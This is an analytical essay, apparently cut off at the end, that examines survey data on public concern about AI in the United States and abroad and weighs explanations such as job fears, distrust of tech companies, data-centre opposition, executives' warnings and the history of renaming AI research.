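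Comparisons with older polls need the same care. In a Gallup survey described in The Star's *Artificial intelligence sparks hope* (2018), 79% of Americans said that AI had had a positive effect on their lives so far. That figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's 9%, because Gallup asked people about their own lives and didn't offer Pew's "equally both" option. In the same survey, 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. In 2026, 71% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. The two questions aren't identical, but the results suggest that fear for jobs was already common in 2018, when many Americans also viewed AI favorably.

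### Who changed

The national figure has been flat since 2023, but it combines two large shifts in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down by age the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% | +13 points |
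| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | −2 |

Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in 2021. Their concern dipped to 39% in 2024 and then rose by eight points in each of the next two years, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. McClain and Park focus on this group, whose members have been booing at graduations. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen every year since 2023, by almost as much as it rose among adults under 30. The margins of error for individual age groups are wider than the full sample's 1.8 points, but neither change looks like noise.

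Young adults have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%, while general concern about AI held steady.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a reversal since 2021. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were about level, at 50% and 51%, and in June 2026 Democrats were ahead by 56% to 49%. If the parties are about the same size, a 15-point gap around the 2023 average of 52% means that roughly 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats were mainly concerned that year. On that estimate, the Republican share has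 since fallen by about 11 points and the Democratic share has risen by about 11.

The change of president in January 2025 explains this shift better than AI products do, since Republicans and Democrats use much the same phones and chatbots. Bishop (2025) noted in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the parties already differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate it, reversing the earlier pattern. Some people's answers to polls about AI may partly reflect their feelings about the people in charge of it.

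YouGov found a wider partisan gap among its volunteer respondents in September 2026, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 (Pew changed the question slightly), but concern about AI stayed at the same level. Most users seem satisfied with the tools. Among all adults, 30% say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say chatbots hurt it. Since about half of adults use chatbots, that is roughly six in ten users who report a benefit and one in ten who report the opposite.

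Many of these satisfied users must still distrust AI, for reasons other than their own chatbot being useless. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Since 51% of adults don't use chatbots, at least 20% of adults must be users who expected this. That is about four in ten users, and the real proportion is probably higher. Age differences also suggest that people can use AI and distrust it. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, at 48%.

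### Other countries

Worry about AI was already more common in rich countries before ChatGPT. In a survey published in 2020, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues at Google asked 10,005 people in eight countries about AI and grouped their feelings as exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. Excitement stood out in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and worry in Australia, Canada, France and the United States.

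Pew Research Center (2025) has since asked its question in 25 countries. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. (The median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked.) About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

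In 2026 Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. A median of 37% were concerned about AI and 41% had mixed feelings, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Concern was three points above the earlier median, but the two medians come from different sets of countries, so they don't show a trend. Pew did find concern growing in some places, according to Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). About seven in ten adults or more in Australia, South Korea and the United States expected AI to eliminate jobs. People in richer countries were more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and the Pew researcher Moira Fagan linked this awareness to a stronger belief that it will eliminate jobs.

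Five days after Pew published its pessimistic report, Gallup published a more positive one, also covering 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In 25 countries, most people who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. Worry was high in Western countries, according to *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026).

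Much of the contradiction between Pew's and Gallup's results comes from the questions they ask. Pew asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited and lets them answer "equally both", which is the most common answer in many countries. Someone who has mixed feelings but expects AI to be useful would be in Pew's middle group but count as positive in Gallup's results. Gallup's results on daily life also leave out people who hadn't heard of AI. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy to understand in one country can be confusing in another, a problem Gallup faced when designing AI questions for more than 140 countries. Microsoft, Gallup's partner on that project, would presumably prefer positive results.

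Ipsos measures excitement and nervousness about AI separately. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the two as nearly equal worldwide and often felt by the same people. Across the 32 countries surveyed, there was more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The year before, the share who thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks had risen from 55% to 59%, while 52% said such products made them nervous, according to *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI. Because Ipsos asks specifically about products and services that use AI, its surveys are the closest thing to a worldwide rating of the AI label. However, the surveys are online, and respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than average.

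Opinion differs widely even among Western countries. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral answer or didn't know. Dessewffy also found left-wing hostility to AI in the United States and Britain but not on the continent. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries.

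Branding does not easily explain these differences, because the same few American companies sell the same chatbots under the same label in Paris and Chicago. If anything, the products work better in English, so disappointment should be greater in France. Politics, newspapers and job markets vary far more between countries than the software does.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of public opinion before and after ChatGPT. A survey company asked the Swiss public the same questions in January and February 2022 and again in July and August 2023. The second round overlapped with the Pew poll that recorded the big jump in the United States.

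The company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, so these weren't probability samples. In the first round, 2,318 people began the questionnaire, 566 dropped out, and 238 failed an attention check that told them to tick red and green in a question about favourite colours. That left 1,514 people, and the second round ended with 1,488. Nearly half of each sample had a university degree, so the company weighted the answers to match the Swiss population on education and political views as well as age, gender and language region.

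Everyone first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. The examples included Siri, driverless cars, shopping recommendations and face recognition. They were also told to disregard machines like those in the Terminator films. The definition addresses a weakness in Pew's series, in which "AI" may have made people think of a robot in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2026.

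Participants then considered seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment, and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide and chose how much control humans should have. The table shows the average answers across all seven.

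| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding is not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% | Unlikely |
| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% | Easily |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% | Easily |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% | Easily |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% | Unlikely |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% | Very unlikely |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% | Easily |
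| AI should decide, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% | Unlikely |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% | Easily |

The combined share of the two "unacceptable" answers rose from 47% to 52%, entirely because more people chose the stronger one. Two-thirds still wanted humans and AI to share the work in some way, down from 72%. Average acceptance clearly fell in four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both numbers), and demand for human control rose in five.

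Acceptance of AI depended more on the type of decision than on the year. About 40% of respondents fully accepted AI for spotting fake news, but only about 3% would let it end a patient's treatment without human oversight. The task also had the largest effect in Langer and colleagues' experiment.

French speakers were less accepting of AI than German speakers in both 2022 and 2023. The gap stayed about the same for most decisions but widened for medical ones, where French speakers became clearly more hostile. After adjusting for age, gender, education, digital skills and politics, German speakers scored 0.14 points higher on the five-point acceptance scale in 2022 and 0.37 points higher in 2023. These estimates are imprecise, and too few Italian speakers took part to say much about them.

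Graduates' views stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell clearly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell clearly only for loans. Averaged across all seven, however, the difference between men and women could be due to chance.

This study comes closest of all the polls to showing that news about chatbots affected opinions of other kinds of AI. Its definition of AI and the seven decisions it asked about did not involve software that writes text or makes pictures, yet people became less willing to let AI price their insurance in the months after chatbots were widely covered in the news. By the second round, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and about 45% had tried it.

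Baumann and colleagues say only that the fall is "associated with" the boom in generative AI, because other things changed in those 17 months. Credit Suisse, one of the country's two biggest banks, collapsed in March 2023, which may have affected how people felt about any loan decisions. Asking about an unrelated technology in both rounds would have shown whether the Swiss had become warier in general.

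### Changes in a country and changes in people

The Swiss study and the published Pew series are repeated cross-sections, meaning that each round is a snapshot of the whole population. They can show that a country's opinion has changed, but not which individuals changed their minds. If 52% of people were mainly concerned in both 2023 and 2026, it could be that nobody changed their mind, or that 20% of the population became worried while another 20% stopped worrying. The figures for age and party suggest that a good deal of this offsetting change has happened.

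The 18-to-29 age group also includes different people than it did in 2021. Anyone aged 18 to 22 in 2026 was too young for Pew's 2021 poll, and those ages make up five of the group's twelve. Part of the 24-point rise in young adults' concern since 2021 may therefore come from newcomers who were wary of AI from the start, rather than from people who once liked it and were let down.

Snapshot polls are even less useful for finding causes. Between December 2022 and August 2023, millions of people tried a chatbot, newspapers covered AI heavily, and well-known researchers warned that it might wipe out humanity. Any of these could have produced the jump. To tell which did, a pollster would have to follow the same people for several years, asking each time which AI products they had used, how well those had worked and how they felt about AI. If disappointment lowers people's opinion of AI, that opinion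 should fall after a bad experience, not before it. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so some have probably answered the question more than once, but the percentages it publishes are for whole samples.

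## Whether disappointment explains the hostility

Pollsters often ask people for opinions they haven't formed yet. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the American political scientist John Zaller argued that most people have a loose collection of reasons for leaning one way or the other, rather than a finished opinion. He called these reasons considerations, and said people answer from whichever ones come to mind, usually things they have recently heard or lived through.

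Suppose six in ten things someone has heard about AI are bad. When a pollster calls, three of the ten come to mind at random, and the person answers negatively if at least two of the three are bad. The chance of a negative answer is about 65% (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If a month of alarming news raises the bad share to seven in ten, the chance rises to 78%. A modest change in what people hear can therefore move a poll by a lot, even if nobody has bought a disappointing product.

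A disappointing product can also influence someone's opinion of AI, but a person who has had one bad experience with a chatbot may have seen fifty headlines about AI. People can't check most of those headlines. On an unfamiliar subject, they tend to accept or reject a claim according to who makes it, so they may rely on a newspaper, a party leader or a trusted friend.

### What has moved opinions of AI

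Public attitudes to earlier technologies can "mirror the news media's stance", according to studies summarised in *AI as We Describe It* (2025). Sanguinetti and Palomo compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that coverage of AI had increased and become more negative, as Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither finding shows that the headlines changed readers' opinions, since editors also print what they think readers already feel.

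*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Those who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a small shift, but five headlines are very few compared with years of news. The participants answered straight away, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted.

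Longer exposure can shift opinion more. Before a public talk at Harvard on the risk that AI might destroy humanity, the typical audience member put the chance at 50% if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded. Afterwards it was 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who knew least about the subject changed their views most, as Zaller would have expected. But an audience that chose to attend such a talk, and already put the risk at 50%, is not typical of the public.

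Small studies have found mixed effects of direct experience on attitudes to AI. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, two groups of 55 people chatted with a counselling chatbot, and the researchers told one group that it was human. Neither group's general attitude to AI changed reliably. In *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, the average attitude score of 34 trainee teachers rose from 3.36 to 3.83 over a course in which they used AI. Neither study tested a product that let people down badly, the most important case for the disappointment explanation.

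Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, and only about one in eight used an experiment within a survey. Most of the explanations below are therefore plausible but supported only by polls.

Party loyalty is one cue whose influence appears in polls. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes daily tracking of American opinion, in which Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the November 2024 election. The paper's possible explanations include Elon Musk's growing association with AI and people's tendency to expect more from a technology when their own side is in power. Trust in AI companies shifted in a similar way. In both 2024 and 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in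 companies to develop AI responsibly, but the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

### Fear for jobs

Graduates who booed AI at commencement speeches often mentioned their job prospects, and more polling supports fear for jobs than any other explanation. That fear also predates ChatGPT. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked people who were mainly concerned about AI to explain why in their own words, and job loss was the most common answer, at 19% (*AI and Human Enhancement*).

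McClain and Park's figures by age allow a rough test of whether fear for jobs drives concern about AI. If it does, the age groups that became most pessimistic about jobs should also have become most concerned about AI.

| Age | Expect AI to reduce jobs, August 2024 | June 2026 | Change | Mainly concerned about AI, August 2024 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | 39% | 55% | +16 |
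| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | 47% | 51% | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | 56% | 47% | −9 |

The groups rank in the same order on both changes, as the jobs explanation predicts. With only four groups, this could be luck. The causation could also run the other way, because people who have come to dislike AI may be more willing to believe anything bad about it.

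The last row is also the explanation's weak point. People aged 50 to 64 became slightly more pessimistic about jobs and much less concerned about AI. Many of them will retire within the twenty years the question covers, so perhaps they expect the job losses to affect other people. If so, expecting job losses is not enough to make someone hostile, and it matters whose jobs they are.

Fear for one's own job doesn't explain the 2023 jump in general concern about AI well either. That summer, 63% of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT thought chatbots would have little or no effect on their jobs, according to TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*. Fear for jobs seems to explain young people's growing hostility since 2024 much better.

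### Data centres and electricity

AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and water. Neighbours have to live with the noise and possibly higher electricity bills, whether or not they use a chatbot. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, lists data centres among the main causes of the hostility because they make the cost of AI so visible. He cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood and 14% said they would support one.

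The backlash has led to the most action against data centres. Axios reported that, by CNBC's count, opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. In one week in 2026, Maine moved towards a statewide ban, and a town in Missouri stopped a $6 billion project after voters had removed half of the city council over it. In *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, Patel mentions shots fired at the houses of politicians who supported data centres, and Molotov cocktails thrown at Sam Altman's house.

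Opposition has also grown quickly. Politico found that the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 41% in July (Wilkins, 2026, *The More People Learn About AI*). Few of the new opponents can have had a data centre built near them in those six months, so most were presumably reacting to news or to AI in general. Some of the opposition may therefore come from hostility to AI, with planning meetings the one place where ordinary people can formally oppose it.

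Data centres have probably done less to cause the backlash than to give it targets and local victories. National concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has been flat since, while the fights over data centres became prominent later. People also object to prisons, warehouses and wind farms near their homes without opposing what they are for.

### Distrust that was already there

In 2015, Krugman notes, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% said the effect was negative. By 2019, Pew's figures were 50% and 33%. Krugman says the public's goodwill was gone by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. He blames both the harm done by social media and "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the way online services get worse once their owners start exploiting users.

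That second cause is a form of disappointment with tech companies rather than with AI. People who had watched their search results fill up with advertisements expected the same companies to spoil the next product too. If Krugman is right, people did carry their judgement of earlier products over to newer ones, but they associated it with "tech", so a company could not avoid it by not labelling its product "AI".

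Old distrust alone can't explain the timing, because it already existed in 2021 and 2022, when concern about AI was 37% and 38%. It more plausibly shaped how people reacted once AI was in the news, much as loyalties do in Zaller's theory. Trust also hasn't fallen steadily. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years before it fell in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### Warnings from AI leaders

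In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Amodei gave his warning about entry-level jobs. Krugman's first explanation for the hostility is that people believed these warnings. He thinks AI companies talked this way for money, both to dazzle investors and to frighten businesses into buying AI before their competitors did. Altman has himself accused Amodei of "fear-based marketing". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar complaint to the Wall Street Journal, saying "you can't say, hey, all white-collar jobs are gone" and then use all the power to build data centres.

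Hoes and Gilardi's experiments partly support this explanation, since headlines about catastrophe made people think a catastrophe more possible. The timing also fits, because the 2023 statement came between the two Pew polls that recorded the jump. But participants rated bias, misinformation and job losses as likelier than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The extinction warnings are not what worries people most, and the best-known warning about jobs came too late to cause the jump.

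Amodei replied in a post on X on August 15, 2026, which Willison quotes at length and Ma reported the next day. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that he or other AI leaders had mainly caused it by talking about risks. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. In his view, ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and AI is only the latest thing they suspect. He also argued that being honest about risks doesn't hurt a company's credibility and may even help it, because people can tell that the risks are real.

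Amodei has an obvious interest in this diagnosis, which clears his own statements of blame, but it is consistent with polls on technology companies from before 2022. The two explanations are easier to combine than the argument between Amodei and his critics suggests, because a person who already distrusts an industry may be especially quick to believe its executives when they say their product could do great damage.

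### Automation that people didn't ask for

Patel rejects the idea that better messaging would help. "AI does not have a marketing problem," he says, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, nearly everyone has seen slop and Google's AI answers, and advertising can't make them ignore their own experience. He attributes the hostility to what he calls "software brain", the habit of seeing the world as a set of databases that code can control. People who think this way see opportunities for automation everywhere. Others feel that the industry is asking them to turn their emails, meetings and friendships into data for a machine, and that this oversimplifies who they are.

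Patel's explanation rests on experience but not on disappointment. Patel's unhappy user never wanted the product, and neither did the people who complained about Copilot buttons in Windows. Krugman similarly argues that much AI use isn't voluntary, since employers require it and Google offers no simple way to switch off its AI answers. A student at the University of North Carolina said in a report covered by Axios that she had to learn AI to stay competitive for jobs even if it conflicted with her ethics.

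Patel's main example is the smart home, which Apple, Google and Amazon have promoted for a decade to people who, he says, just don't care. Gottfried and colleagues' figures look better for the industry. About 35% of American adults have a smart speaker, although only 13% have a robot vacuum cleaner with AI features and 11% have a thermostat with AI features.

People do want some kinds of automation. In Pew's 2021 survey, 57% said they would be excited about AI that could do household chores, and 46% about AI that could do repetitive tasks at work, which would concern only 26%. For customer service calls, 47% would be concerned and 27% excited. People seem to want machines to do their chores but object when machines take over conversations, which language models handle much better than chores. This claim is narrower than Patel's but easier to defend.

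### Timing

People have to try something before it can disappoint them, and most adults hadn't used ChatGPT when Pew Research Center recorded the jump in concern in the summer of 2023.

Between December 2022 and that summer, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 among both older groups. The rise was at least as large among people over 50 as among younger adults, even though people over 50 were still half as likely to use ChatGPT in 2026. If disappointment among chatbot users had driven the increase, it should have been largest among the young.

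Daniel Castro, then director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, gave TechNewsWorld two other reasons. He said that Americans mostly saw negative headlines about AI, and that what they meant by "AI" had changed since 2021, when nobody was asking consumers about language models. The second reason fits the brand argument rather well, because the word stayed the same while its meaning changed, which has nothing to do with broken promises.

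Disappointment could have played a part in the souring since 2025, because by then many people had used AI products, encountered them at work and seen plenty of slop. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But it had been 40% in 2023. It fell while the early, error-prone chatbots were spreading and rose again after they had improved, the opposite of what disappointment with quality would produce.

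### What people complain about

The reasons people gave Pew in 2021 are useful because they predate the boom. The percentages are shares of the 37% of adults who were mainly concerned.

| Main worry about AI, November 2021 | Share of concerned adults |
|---|---|
| People will lose their jobs | 19% |
| Privacy, surveillance or hacking | 16% |
| Loss of human connection and qualities | 12% |
| AI becoming too powerful | 8% |
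| People misusing it | 8% |
| People relying on it too much | 7% |
| Failures and flaws in the technology | 6% |

Failures came last of these. Six per cent of 37% is about 2% of all adults.

Four years later Pew asked a similar question of the 57% who rated the risks of AI for society as high, and reported the answers in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. The most common answer, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. A schoolteacher worried that children would hand the struggle of learning over to AI, which assumes that AI does the homework well enough.

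However, a question about risks prompts people to talk about threats, and someone who thinks AI is a useless gimmick may not call it risky. Pew also asked the 18% who rated the benefits of AI as low to explain why, which is a fairer test because people who think AI doesn't work could easily say so there. About a third of them again said that AI would erode human abilities and connections, which was the most common reason.

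Similarly, nearly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, a complaint they would be unlikely to make if they thought it didn't work. Most of the distrustful Reddit posts about generative AI called it unreliable or incompetent, but the writers were largely people who used it. Disappointment is common among users discussing the tools but rare when the public as a whole discusses AI.

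### Users, non-users and other countries

If bad products caused the hostility, people who use AI should dislike it more than people who don't. Most research suggests the opposite. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more, and an analysis of many studies in which familiarity lowered people's sense of risk. AI experts, who presumably know more about its failures than anyone, are also more positive than the public. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 47% of the experts it surveyed were more excited than concerned about AI, against 11% of the public, and that 56% expected AI to be good for the United States, against 17%.

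Many experts earn their living from AI, and users may have chosen it because they already liked it. Comparing users with non-users therefore can't show how much using AI changes people's opinions of it.

Young people are an exception because they use chatbots more than older people do but are the most negative about them. Patel cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27% to 18% in a year, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. McClain and Park report that adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as to say chatbots help it. This hostility comes from experience, so it gives the disappointment explanation some support. But a person whose creativity suffers because the chatbot writes everything is complaining about a tool that works, and young people's fear for their jobs has grown faster than any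 other age group's.

Comparisons between countries give less support to the idea that fear of job losses explains the hostility. About seven in ten South Koreans expect AI to eliminate jobs, roughly the same share as in the United States, yet only 16% of South Koreans told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly concerned about AI. In the eight-country survey by Kelley and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT, South Koreans stood out for describing AI as useful. They seem to expect the same job losses as Americans but to see more benefit from AI.

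Media cues could explain some of these differences. Brauner and colleagues describe a comparison of 57 articles about the program AlphaGo's 2016 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol, in which Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to portray AlphaGo as no threat. They also cite a survey in China that linked media use to seeing more advantages in AI, possibly because the government controls the media. Disappointment is a weaker explanation because the products differ so little between countries. Distrust of technology companies might also vary by country, but Krugman's evidence for this is entirely American.

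### Whether AI has fallen short

The disappointment explanation assumes that AI has delivered less than people expected. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for human-level AI, concluded the opposite in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), after checking the forecasts of the previous 18 months. He scored his own predictions alongside those of AI researchers, company leaders, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

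| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
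| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most of the others, but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Expecting what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

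Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Todd says that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted in July 2025 that AI would make progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy". (Schmidt's optimism hasn't made him popular. Students loudly booed him when he heralded AI in a commencement speech.)

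Epoch AI, a research group, reported a less dramatic result. It looked only at forecasts for 2025 and found that the median one was mostly about right. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the models reached 40.7%. The largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where the models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. Nobody in either exercise seems to have been badly disappointed by the technology's progress.

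Marcus's case holds up better than his forecast, because most of it is about AI's effects on society. A mathematical proof doesn't help a student whose classmates cheat or a family whose electricity bill has gone up. Todd also agrees that AI hasn't yet had a large effect on economic growth or employment, as most forecasters had expected. Marcus is also right that language models are unreliable, since the best ones still sometimes fail at questions people find easy.

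So AI has mostly lived up to the promises about what it can do, but not to those about how much it will improve people's lives. Amodei concedes that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. People can be disappointed by that without ever having used a chatbot. Their disappointment is a judgement on the industry's conduct, so a more accurate name reader or email assistant would do little to change it.

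### Hype that people believe

If people are hostile to AI mainly because they feel threatened by it, hype should hurt opinion more when people believe it, and most of the evidence above fits this. People who think AI is advancing too quickly, or that it will eliminate jobs, have accepted much of what the industry says about AI.

The survey by Brauner and colleagues suggests a refinement. They asked 1,100 Germans, a representative sample, about 71 things that AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards or treating people as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them on how likely, how risky, how useful and how good or bad they would be. The researchers then worked out which ratings predicted the overall verdict on each possibility:

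overall verdict = 0.71 × perceived benefit − 0.50 × perceived risk

All three are in standard deviations, so something that people saw as one standard deviation more useful than average, and equally more risky, would still get a slightly positive verdict (+0.21). Together the two ratings explained 96% of the variation in the verdicts, probably because "useful" and "good" were nearly the same question to many people. People's estimates of how likely something was had no significant effect.

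Believing a claim about AI can therefore make people like AI more or less, depending on whether the claimed outcome would be good or bad for them. A public that believed AI was about to cure cancer, for example, would probably like it more.

People now seem to believe the alarming claims about AI and doubt the attractive ones. In Pew's latest poll, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 5% expected more. Amodei says that most people find the promise to cure cancer deceptive. Distrust could produce this pattern. Buyers discount a seller's boasts because the seller gains from them, but an executive who says that the product may wreck the job market seems to be admitting something. If Krugman is right, investors heard the same statement as a boast, but that hardly matters to other listeners.

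In Zaller's terms, a distrusted industry that talks constantly about both danger and abundance mainly gives its audience reasons to be afraid. The promises people disbelieve still do some damage, because they leave people with few good things to recall when a pollster calls. But this hostility won't necessarily fade as the hype is tested. Todd found that company leaders' claims tended to come true a little late, and people frightened by those claims will not feel better when the claims come true.

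## Dropping or replacing the name

If some of the hostility to AI is a reaction to the name, the simplest remedy is to change the name. Researchers tried this after the second AI winter, companies are trying it now, and in September 2026 the US president ordered his departments to do it.

### What researchers called their work after the winter

Drew McDermott predicted in 1984 that a backlash would send researchers hurrying to rename their projects, and some later did. New York Times technology reporter John Markoff wrote in October 2005 that, when the field's reputation was at its worst, some researchers and programmers stayed away from the name "artificial intelligence" because they didn't want people to see them as "wild-eyed dreamers". Their alternatives included machine learning, informatics, knowledge-based systems and computational intelligence. In 2007 the entrepreneur Alex Castro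 told The Economist that investors disliked the term "voice recognition" because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that hadn't worked as promised.

These are recollections, and Markoff's "some" could mean a handful of people or half the field. Researchers also had other reasons to prefer a different name. Arthur Samuel of IBM had popularised "machine learning" in 1959, and the journal *Machine Learning* first appeared in 1986, before the market for Lisp machines collapsed. When the University of Edinburgh created its Division of Informatics in 1998, it was merging departments of AI, cognitive science and computer science and needed a name that covered all three.

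Research papers give firmer evidence that the work itself changed. In 2019 MIT Technology Review analysed the abstracts of 16,625 papers posted since 1993 in the AI section of a large public archive. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became rarer, while "data" and "network" became more common. Researchers who had switched from writing rules to fitting models to data had good reason to say "machine learning", whether or not "AI" carried a stigma. The analysis can't show how many people avoided the AI label, because it covered only papers filed under AI. A better test would take researchers who described their work as AI in grant applications in 1986 and check what they called similar work in 1992, but nobody seems to have published one.

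Many researchers kept the name. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* began in 1993, when newspaper coverage of AI was near its low point. In 2007 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence dropped "American" from its name but kept "Artificial Intelligence".

Neural networks are a clearer case of deliberate renaming. They were out of fashion in the early 2000s, when Geoffrey Hinton led a small group of researchers still working on them. He and several colleagues later popularised the term "deep learning". Yann LeCun, one of the group, jokingly called it the "deep learning conspiracy". The new name probably persuaded some reviewers to read papers they would otherwise have rejected. But the name hardly mattered by 2012, when most of the field finally accepted neural networks after one won a well-known image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26%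 for the runner-up.

### Selling the absence of AI

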